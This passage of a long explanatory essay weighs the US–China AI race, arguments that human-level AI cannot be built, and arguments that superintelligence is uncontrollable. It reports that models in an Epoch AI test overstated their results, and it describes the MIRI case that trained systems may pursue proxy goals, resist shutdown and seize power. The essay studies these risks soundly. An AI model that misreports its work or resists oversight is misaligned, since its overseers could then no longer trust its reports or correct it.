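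The payoffs also change when one side is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while a state that pauses removes its own contribution to that risk but slows its progress. When the two are nearly level, the fear of being overtaken is strongest and tends to outweigh the reasons to pause, so both race. When one is clearly ahead, another outcome becomes possible, called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

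Subversion is the best theoretical case against pausing alone, because the less careful project goes ahead and everyone still bears its risk. But in the model, the leader still does best by pausing, even though the laggard won't, because the leader will probably win anyway. Grace reaches a similar result with a different model. Even when the danger is only 7% and the rival spends everything on speed, a player may do best to spend everything on safety, because the rival can use half of what that work achieves. This result depends on the rival actually using that safety work.

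### Would China overtake a slower United States?

Much of the dispute in the United States is about rules that would hardly slow anyone. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, Scott Alexander estimated that the safety bills then being debated would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round might add another 1%. The United States had about 10 times as much computing power as China. A 2% cost increase would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times, while selling China advanced chips could reduce it to about 2 times.

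This is a good answer to people who oppose testing and disclosure rules because of China. It doesn't show that the United States could risk a real slowdown. Alexander concedes that much stronger rules could matter later, perhaps in the 2030s, when China may have solved its chip shortage.

A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, starts from a finding by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months, measured by release date. The author suspects the true American lead is about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months.

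ChinaTalk then estimates how much of China's progress depends on American progress, using figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which, based on past experience, should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk therefore puts Chinese labs 6 to 7 months behind now, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely.

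ChinaTalk calls this close following "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind one another. Besides using distillation, labs that are a few months behind can draft by buying training data for a fraction of its original price, learning which methods worked, and stealing secrets.

If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to learn from. If American companies held finished models back for an extra six months, for example, their Chinese rivals would lose about six months of new models to study, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shorten the lead, but by less than one might expect, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months and the relation is logarithmic, each halving of American computing power would shorten the lead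 by a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

The author acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce and that other estimates vary a good deal. It is also uncertain how many months an advantage in computing power is worth. Alexander puts a tenfold advantage at one to two years, while the Institute for Progress's rate implies about 11 months.

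Events in late 2026 fit the view that chips matter more than know-how. On November 19, an American rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies from renting advanced computing power abroad. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, these rentals had provided nearly a quarter of China's supply, and smuggled chips another fifth. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, may have to delay its next model until 2027. A person familiar with its competitor Moonshot said Moonshot's major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power.

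### The case against relying on the lead

A Chinese lab with chips and good researchers can keep making progress if American labs stop. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese labs to a water-skier, who can never overtake the boat, but the comparison fails here because a skier sinks when the boat stops. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, though many work in the United States. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model improved because of design changes, and denies that distillation was responsible.

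By ChinaTalk's numbers, if American labs stopped completely, Chinese labs would catch up in about 7 months at their present pace, or perhaps 14 if they had to rely on their own computing power. Slowing to half speed would double those times, but it wouldn't increase the total delay possible before the United States lost its lead, because each month of delay uses up a month of lead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of 7 months would be too short for that, and a lead of 13 or 14 months would cover only the low end.

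American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Stopping the copying would widen the gap between American and Chinese labs, but a slowdown by American labs would then do less to slow Chinese ones. Cutting off Chinese labs therefore conflicts to some extent with counting on their dependence.

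China may escape its chip shortage too. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that American pressure may speed up the move to domestic chips. That move looks slow. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, one analysis projects that chips from Huawei, China's main supplier, will have only 4% of the total computing capacity of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

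The most serious worry is that a lead of a few months may soon matter more than it used to. If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, the country with better systems also improves them faster, and a seven-month lead could come to mean a much larger difference in capability. One slowdown that ChinaTalk considers would limit this use of AI. A rival that accepted no such limit might then gain ground faster than past averages suggest. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

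### Does China want to win this race?

All of this assumes that the Chinese government would keep pursuing superintelligence if the United States held back. Rendall and colleagues think that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives some evidence for this. China's main AI plan is about using AI across industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort would require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and even if the government is indifferent now, it could change its mind if the United States stopped and gave China a chance to take the lead.

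*US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China*, a September 2026 report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relayed the Chinese industry analyst Ma Jihua's view that American calls for a slowdown were a way to hold China back. "No company will actually slow down," Ma said. People in Washington say much the same about China. This mutual mistrust could be the only reason either side races if they are in an assurance game, but it would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would race anyway.

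A larger lead might not make Americans comfortable with slowing down either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian infers from American policy that the implicit one is "the larger, the better". If no lead is ever large enough, the size of the lead is not what prevents a slowdown. People who believe that it is could estimate how many months of delay safety work needs and compare that with their estimate of the American lead.

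## The case that human-level or superhuman AI cannot be built

A race to superintelligence can have a winner only if somebody can build it. Several philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists have argued that nobody can, or not within any span of time that matters, but they disagree about why. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks human thought goes beyond anything an ordinary computer can compute. Landgrebe and Smith think the brain is too complex for anyone to model. Van Rooij, Guest and their colleagues are willing to assume that thought is computation and that the right program exists, but they hold that finding it would take an astronomical amount of time and data. (The claim that nobody could make a superintelligence safe is a different one, since it assumes that somebody can build it.)

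### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules can yield every truth of arithmetic. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that minds must therefore be more than machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the idea into a theory about the physics of the brain.

Their argument concerns statements that every whole number has some property which anyone can check by calculation, one number at a time. Logicians call these Π1 statements. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) sets out the argument in steps, roughly as follows:

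1. Suppose a machine M can establish exactly the Π1 statements that an ideal mathematician, H, can establish. The statements M can establish are the theorems of some formal system S.
2. Gödel's method yields a Π1 statement, G, that is true exactly when S does not prove it.
3. If S proves only true Π1 statements, it does not prove G, because a proof of G would make G false. So G is true.
4. H can follow this reasoning and therefore knows that G is true. M cannot establish G, so H can do something that M cannot.
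5. M could have been any machine, so no machine matches H.

Steps 2 and 3 are mathematics that nobody disputes, but step 4 has a problem. H's reasoning shows only that *if* S proves nothing false, then G is true, and M can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, H must also know that S proves nothing false, which for a system of this kind amounts to knowing that S is consistent. Since S is supposed to describe H's own mathematical reasoning, H would have to know that this reasoning, written out as a program of perhaps billions of lines, never leads to a contradiction.

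Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if H is a machine, H cannot prove that it is consistent. The argument assumes that H knows it is consistent, which someone who thinks H is a machine has no reason to grant. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960.

Against Professional Philosophy explicitly states the assumption that H never endorses a false Π1 statement, or is at least entitled to trust the system in question. Mechanists answer that real people make mistakes. A defender can reply that these are slips, which an ideal mathematician would correct. But Gottlob Frege's mistake was not a slip. He built a system of logic on axioms he had thought about for years, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

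Even if Penrose's argument worked, it would apply only to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that Penrose allows that human thought could be another kind of computation. An engineer who understood that kind might be able to build a device that used it.

The argument also doesn't show that any particular theorem people care about is beyond an ordinary computer. G is constructed so that one particular system can't prove it, and a second machine with G among its axioms can prove it in one line. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is equivalent to a Π1 statement and so belongs to the class of truths that Lucas and Penrose had in mind. A proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. Penrose's argument didn't imply that a machine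 would fail at this, so the proof doesn't refute him, but it shows how much a machine could do even if he were right.

### Is the brain too complex to model?

The 2025 edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book keeps the first edition's thesis that AGI is mathematically impossible. Rapaport's reply to the first edition, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), divides their argument into eight steps. In short, they argue that engineers can match human intelligence only by emulating the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves. They say nobody can build such a model because the brain is a complex system.

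Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if its behaviour cannot be averaged over time and space without losing information, and if what it does next depends on more than its last step or two. In a conversation, for example, a remark may depend on something said an hour earlier, and no collection of past conversations is a fair sample of the next one. They conclude that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". This is a real problem for machine learning, which works best when new cases resemble the ones it was trained on.

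Rapaport objects that the impossibility Landgrebe and Smith claim is different from the one they support. They say that AGI is impossible in the way that a general solution to the halting problem is. (Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.) But they give no such proof for brains. They show only that complex systems fit no *known* type of mathematical model. They reply that a suitable new type would require a discovery greater than the calculus, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled that out. Rapaport rightly calls this an appeal to authority, and hunter-gatherers could not have imagined the calculus either. He adds that the textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith rely on describes such systems as algorithmic.

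His other objection seems stronger, because it would hold even if nobody found a better kind of mathematics. He distinguishes emulating a brain, which means reproducing its inner workings in detail, from simulating what it does by any means, which is all AGI needs. There is also no generic brain to emulate, since people vary widely in intelligence, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere in the human range.

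Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results deviate exponentially from reality. That is a good reason to distrust long forecasts. A weather model cannot predict whether it will rain on a given day three months ahead, because small errors grow too fast, but it can still produce storms that form and move much as real ones do. Similarly, a program might hold a sensible conversation even if it could never predict what a particular person will say tomorrow.

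They also count steam engines and computers among the systems that mathematics cannot fully analyse. People built both, and the steam engine in particular is evidence against the claim that engineers cannot build what they cannot model.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that an AI would have to act among other complex systems, such as traffic and people, and that inexact predictions of these systems are not good enough. For self-driving cars, they ask for the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. If they were right, this would limit what AI can do, however it thinks. But no human driver meets their standard. Rapaport suggests judging the cars by whether the total number of serious accidents falls. He also argues that partial models may be necessary as well as sufficient, because a creature that attended to everything around it could never act.

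Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about language is easier to check. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network whose replies would suit any given conversation. Rapaport also had doubts about chatbots in 2023. He thought they only appeared to understand, and that statistical learning would need help from programs that reason with explicit symbols. Companies have since trained networks that can converse on almost any subject, though none replies suitably every time. Landgrebe and Smith's prediction may still hold if they meant perfect replies, but it looks wrong if they meant replies about as good as a person's, which is the only standard that matters for AGI.

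### The problem called AI-by-Learning

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, concede much more to AI engineers. They assume for the sake of argument that human thought is computation, so that some program could in principle behave as people do. They then ask how hard it would be to find such a program by learning from examples of human behaviour.

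They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia's data are free of errors and bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task has these parts:

- A situation *s* is a string of *n* bits, and a behaviour is a string of *m* bits.
- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B_s* is the set of behaviours that a person might display in situation *s*.
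- *D* is the probability distribution from which Ingenia draws pairs, each consisting of a situation and a behaviour.
- *K* is the greatest length that Ingenia's program may have.

Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, for which

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that the program, in a situation drawn at random, does something that a person might do. The fraction on the right is the probability of achieving this by picking behaviours at random. So the program only has to beat random guessing by ε(n), and Ingenia only has to find such a program with probability δ(n). Both quantities can be small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If ε(n) is 1/n and a situation takes *n* = 1,000 bits to describe, the program only has to beat chance by a tenth of a percentage point.

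The task is deliberately easy. If it is still out of reach, the task real engineers face, with messy data and higher standards, must be even harder.

### What "NP-hard" means

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Compare a method that takes n³ steps with one that takes 2ⁿ steps, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second:

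| Size (n) | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.03 milliseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

A faster computer hardly helps with the 2ⁿ method. Doubling its speed allows *n* to rise by one.

Some problems have answers that are easy to check even if they are hard to find. For example, you can quickly confirm that an exam timetable has no clashes, though devising one may take very long. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

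NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst cases. Finding the shortest delivery route is NP-hard, but companies plan routes every day because many of the cases that come up are manageable and a good route is enough. Similarly, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, note that choosing a rational action has intractable special cases, yet people choose actions all day, often sensibly.

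### How the proof works

Van Rooij and colleagues prove by reduction that AI-by-Learning is intractable. They show that a fast method for it would also solve a problem already known to be intractable.

That other problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives a size limit *k* and samples (x, y), in which x is a string of *n* bits and y is a single bit. They must decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either an efficient program no longer than *k* predicts y from x perfectly, or no program within that limit, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With n = 1,000 and c = 0.5, that is better than a coin toss by about three in ten billion. A result that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 implies that telling the two cases apart is intractable, even though it looks easy.

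Now suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance in this way:

1. Treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, set K equal to k, and run Ingenia's method on the samples.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples, counting how often it predicts y correctly.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

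If a perfect program does exist, Ingenia's method will probably find something better than chance within a reasonable number of runs. If it succeeds in only 1% of runs, the probability that 500 runs all fail is about 0.7%. Even if a successful run yields a program that is right only 51% of the time, a test on 100,000 fresh samples would easily distinguish it from a coin toss. If no perfect program exists, the promise rules out any program that clearly beats a coin toss, so no run can produce one. The procedure therefore quickly gives the right answer with high probability. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, Ingenia's fast method cannot exist.

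Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI engineers produce in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may look human in casual use but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They argue that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because if engineers could quickly build the pieces and fit them together, they would have a fast method for building the whole. Van Rooij and Guest repeated the conclusion in a 2026 paper, and Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quotes van Rooij as saying that technology companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition.

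They also argue that nobody can call AGI inevitable without a tractable procedure that provably finds it. Nobody has one, but a search can succeed without a proof beforehand that it will. The argument therefore counts against certainty that AGI is coming, without giving any reason to think that it isn't.

### Whose behaviour is it?

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof isn't about human behaviour. He points out that the symbol *D* has two meanings. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, *D* is the distribution of what people do in different situations. In the reduction, *D* is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. A method could learn human behaviour very well and fail completely on that other distribution, and then the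 reduction would not work.

The proof does work if Ingenia's method has to succeed on every distribution, and the appendix to the 2024 paper requires this. But then AI-by-Learning is a misleading name for the general problem of learning any pattern from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved, given standard assumptions about NP, that no fast method can learn every pattern that some short program could produce. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are unlearnable in this way.

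For example, let y be one bit of the output when a good cipher encrypts x with a secret key. A short program that contains the key predicts y perfectly, but nobody can work out the key from examples in any reasonable time. A method that could learn everything would have to break the cipher, but a method for learning to behave like a person wouldn't, because people can't break it either.

Guerzhoy also offers a *reductio ad absurdum*. If "human behaviour" is replaced throughout the proof with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition, the mathematics stays the same. Learning to label those photographs should therefore be intractable too, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that people deal with an unlimited range of situations while ImageNet is one fixed task, which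 is a real difference, but their proof doesn't use it.

Guerzhoy sees further obstacles to repairing the proof. One is inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Networks that do well on images have a bias that suits the structure of natural images. No bias suits every distribution, but one that suited human behaviour might make it learnable even if a blind search would be impractically slow. Guerzhoy says this isn't directly an error in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, though people sometimes describe it as an oversight. A theorem about all methods on all distributions already covers methods with biases. Bias becomes a problem when someone tries to prove the result for human behaviour alone, and Guerzhoy admits that nobody knows whether a suitable bias for AGI exists.

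The most promising way to repair the argument would be to show that human behaviour itself contains unlearnable patterns. Van Rooij and colleagues think that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If so, a full record of human behaviour would include the inputs and outputs of arbitrary programs, and some of those are unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that people carry out long computations in written steps. Including those steps in the data makes learning easier, while leaving them out makes the problem artificial, like predicting someone's encrypted messages without the key. He also doubts that people run arbitrary programs, as opposed to familiar ones whose code may already be in the training data.

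Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in 2026 in the journal that had published the proof. Van Rooij and Guest restated their conclusion the same year in a paper that relies on the 2024 result and does not address the question of arbitrary distributions.

Another difficulty concerns the size of the situations an AI must handle. Almost no random string of letters is something a person might say in reply to a question, but a chatbot's reply very often is. At the size of an ordinary conversation, chatbots therefore beat chance by a huge margin and easily clear the bar that Ingenia faced, although van Rooij and colleagues write that existing AIs fail to meet it. They could reply that the margin has to hold as situations grow indefinitely, which no test at one size can show. But then the theorem sets no limit on a system that only has to handle situations of the size that people handle. Setting one would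 require calculating the resources needed at that size, which the proof does not do.

Evolution is a further reason for doubt. In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy argues that if people are wholly physical, and if producing a physical system with human-level language is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or people appeared on Earth by an exponentially unlikely accident. He finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP. Van Rooij and colleagues can avoid this dilemma if they claim only what their theorem covers, which is copying behaviour from samples, because evolution had no human behaviour to copy. The dilemma is harder to avoid if they conclude that engineers cannot remake the mind by *any* route, because evolution has already produced minds by trial and error.

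### Thinking like a person and changing the world

Even if van Rooij and colleagues had proved everything they claim, their theorem would leave open whether AI can become superintelligent or transformative. Under their definition, a program's behaviour is a success only if a person might behave that way. A chess program that plays better than any grandmaster often makes moves that no person would make, and each of those moves would count as an error. The same goes for a program that designs a better drug by steps no chemist would take.

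They do object to the idea that AI can replace workers. They say companies manage it only with a fast-growing number of hidden, badly paid human workers. That is an empirical claim about the industry, which the theorem neither supports nor undermines.

The Lucas–Penrose argument is even less relevant to AI's effects, because an economy does not depend on anyone recognising that the Gödel sentence of their own mind is true.

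Landgrebe and Smith come closer, since their argument about acting in a complex world would limit what machines can do. Yet they expect AI to do a great deal. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, they write that the challenge ahead is "finding new occupations for those whose labour will be mechanised", which they think society will do. If that mechanisation went far enough, it would be transformative AI, even if no machine thought like a person. Rapaport remarks that a machine that couldn't understand a pun might still rule the world.

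In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern disputes the wider claim that AI must remain weak in practice because hard problems require so much computation. He argues that an AI could use more computing resources, and that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate reward. For instance, a slightly better player may win most games against a rival, and neither has to solve the hard problems perfectly because both face the same ones.

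Many other sceptical arguments concern only one design, the language model. Guerzhoy's 2026 paper sorts well-known doubts about language models by the kind of limit they imply. He finds that a surprising number amount to the claim that such models could not *learn* some ability from a feasible amount of data, even if a computer could in principle have that ability. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, argues that human-level language requires an internal model of how the world works, which language models lack. If LeCun is right, engineers need a different design, and he has proposed one.

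The arguments that would count against transformative AI, if they succeeded, are less philosophical. They include Dettmers's argument from the physical limits of computing hardware and the economic argument from falling research productivity. Both concern how much useful performance people can get for their money, whatever the machine's thoughts are like. Because they rest on measurements and trends, they can show at most that transformative AI is improbable or will be slow to arrive.

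### AI's results in 2026

Silicon Reckoner's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* describes a paper that was sceptical about AI in mathematics. The paper anticipated that automation would become routine in some mathematical work, such as checking proofs, but emphasised the difficulty of settling recognised open questions. AI settled several such questions in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Most open problems are evidently still hard for AI, but it is no longer possible to argue that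 AI cannot settle open problems.

Worst-case hardness is a poor guide to particular cases. By July 2026 an AI model had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old conjecture in algebra, in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to be found by brute-force search. Finding things that are easy to check is hard in general, but the model didn't need a method that works in every case.

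Hardness assumptions can also turn out to be wrong. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, working from a proof by an internal Anthropic model, refuted two assumptions that theorists had long used to argue that certain problems have no faster solution (*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*). The improvement is tiny (one running time fell from about n² to n^1.9992), and it doesn't affect whether P ≠ NP. Still, the refutation is a reason for some caution about arguments that rest on unproved hardness assumptions.

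Landgrebe and Smith could accept all of this, because they always distinguished systems with strict rules, such as mathematics, from complex ones. A better test of their view is work in which no rule determines whether the answer is good. Epoch AI ran such a test using tasks from its own research and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six recent models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

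That is roughly the pattern that Landgrebe and Smith would predict, and van Rooij and colleagues could cite it as an example of decoys failing a careful test. But the scores don't seem to show a permanent limit. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% when graded by hand against Epoch AI's standard for its staff. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. These results suggest that the models were not yet good enough. Concluding that they never could be would require a reason to expect the scores to stop rising, and neither group's argument includes one.

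The shortfall matters more for superintelligence than for ordinary automation, because many forecasts of superintelligence rely on AI that improves AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results.

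AI has not yet transformed the economy either. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". In the industrial revolution, too, steam engines were at work in Britain for many decades before they added much to its productivity.

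## The case that superintelligence would end badly whatever is done

Some people think that a superintelligence would be a disaster however carefully its builders worked. Even if they are right, people could still avoid the disaster by not building one. "Whatever is done" here means whatever the builders do, and the best-known defenders of the claim want to stop them.

### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

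The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody could control a superintelligence. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared the task to building a perpetual motion machine. Its makers would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, even if it improves itself or someone hacks it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, reconstructs his argument that guaranteeing safety would mean writing the most complex software ever without a bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. Nobody has done this with any complex program, and an extinction would leave no chance to try again. Proving the original code safe wouldn't be enough, because a system that rewrites itself could store parts of its code somewhere else.

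Most bugs kill nobody, so the outcome depends on the chance of a fatal one and how that chance changes over time. If it stays at 1% a year, the probability of surviving a century is 37%, and it keeps falling towards zero after that. If it starts at 1% but shrinks by a tenth each year, the probability of never having a fatal failure is about 90%. A 10% chance of extinction would still be appalling, but extinction would not be inevitable. Yampolskiy's argument only works if the yearly risk stays up, and he expects it to because the machine keeps getting more capable while people do not.

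Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, also argues that safety and control conflict in principle. He uses the example of a self-driving car. Under "explicit" control, the car stops immediately when the passenger tells it to, even in the middle of a highway. Under "delegated" control, it stops at a gym without being told to, because it has judged that the passenger needs a workout.

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox: a machine ordered to "Disobey!" cannot comply, whatever it does. This shows that nothing can follow every possible order, which is also true of soldiers and taxi drivers. A car that ignored contradictory orders and obeyed all the others would be under as much control as anyone wants. He argues against delegated control on the grounds that a superintelligent adviser must have values different from ours, or it would be of little use. But a doctor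 who wants exactly what the patient wants can still be useful, because the doctor knows more. Yampolskiy even allows that a system that gave up some capability in return for some control could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

Yampolskiy's more practical argument is better. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, he argues that controlling an AI requires people to explain its choices, predict them, and check both the explanations and the predictions. Nobody can do this for today's systems. Engineers can test a flight-booking program for mistakes they foresee, such as booking a departure after the date the traveller has to arrive, but they have no such list of mistakes for a machine that does new physics. People can sometimes guarantee limits on a system's behaviour without predicting exactly what it will do. A chess program's next move may surprise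 its programmer, who still knows it will be legal because the program follows the written rules of chess. But nobody has written equivalent rules for what would make a new scientific discovery harmless.

### What undecidability rules out

Yampolskiy also appeals to a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. It extends Turing's result about whether programs stop to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain kind of behaviour and others lack it, no single method can tell, for every program, which kind it is. Never causing harm is a behaviour of this sort. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, give an informal proof for alignment, meaning that an AI does what its makers intend:

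1. Suppose there were a verifier, V, that could read the code of any AI and always report correctly whether it would ever misbehave.
2. Someone could then write an AI, M, that contains a copy of V and runs it on M's own code.
3. M's author programs it to misbehave if V reports that M is safe, and to behave perfectly if V reports that M is unsafe.
4. V is wrong about M in both cases, so there can be no such verifier.

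The conclusion that no single verifier works for all programs doesn't imply that there is some program no verifier can get right. Anyone can verify a program that prints "hello" and stops, and Yampolskiy himself says that a simple noughts-and-crosses program is fully verifiable.

A builder can use a verifier that sometimes answers "don't know" and approves a program only when it finds a proof that the program is safe. Such a verifier can't wrongly approve M, but it will also fail to approve some safe programs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Gödel's theorem to argue that this is unavoidable, because some true statements about an AGI's safety will have no proof in any adequate formal system. If the verifier doesn't approve a design, the builder can choose a different one.

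Melo and colleagues describe two ways builders might design an AI with a proof of safety. They could start from components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. Or they could take any AI that is certain to stop, run each output through a judging program, and substitute a harmless reply for any output the program rejects. The combined system then provably never produces anything the program rejects. For this to work, an agent that acts in an endless loop would need a limit on its number of steps. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judging program, because that requires an exact definition of harm.

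Yampolskiy accepts that designers could in theory avoid Rice's theorem by building a particular AI with safety in mind, but he doubts that they will. In 2020 a leading machine learning conference might draw 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the rest, he estimates, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first AGI, and the other 91% of the time humanity would face an "arbitrary" AI. That is a guess based on a head count, and hiring or regulation could change it. His argument here also rests on a forecast about what people will choose to do rather than on a theorem.

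The forecast does look well supported in one respect. Developers train today's large models rather than assembling them from parts with proven properties. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects results showing that verifying even simple properties of common kinds of neural network is computationally hard in the worst case, though he notes that these results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. He also thinks AIs that are each safe alone could do harm together, so a proof about one model would never be enough. He concludes that safety is permanent work, like public health, rather than a problem with a final solution. Yampolskiy considers much the same mathematics but wants a permanent ban.

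### If anyone builds it with present methods

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The book states a condition that its title leaves out. It says everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

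The argument starts with how engineers make these systems. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in new circumstances. Training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks also trains it to pursue goals persistently, and those goals may only resemble the intended ones, much as natural selection for eating well left people with a love of ice cream. Whatever the system's goal, more resources would help it succeed, and people who might switch it off would be in the way. MIRI's *The Problem* adds that the makers could not learn by trial and error. Good behaviour from a system that has no chance of seizing power is poor evidence of what it would do with a real chance, and if it did seize power, the makers might not get another attempt.

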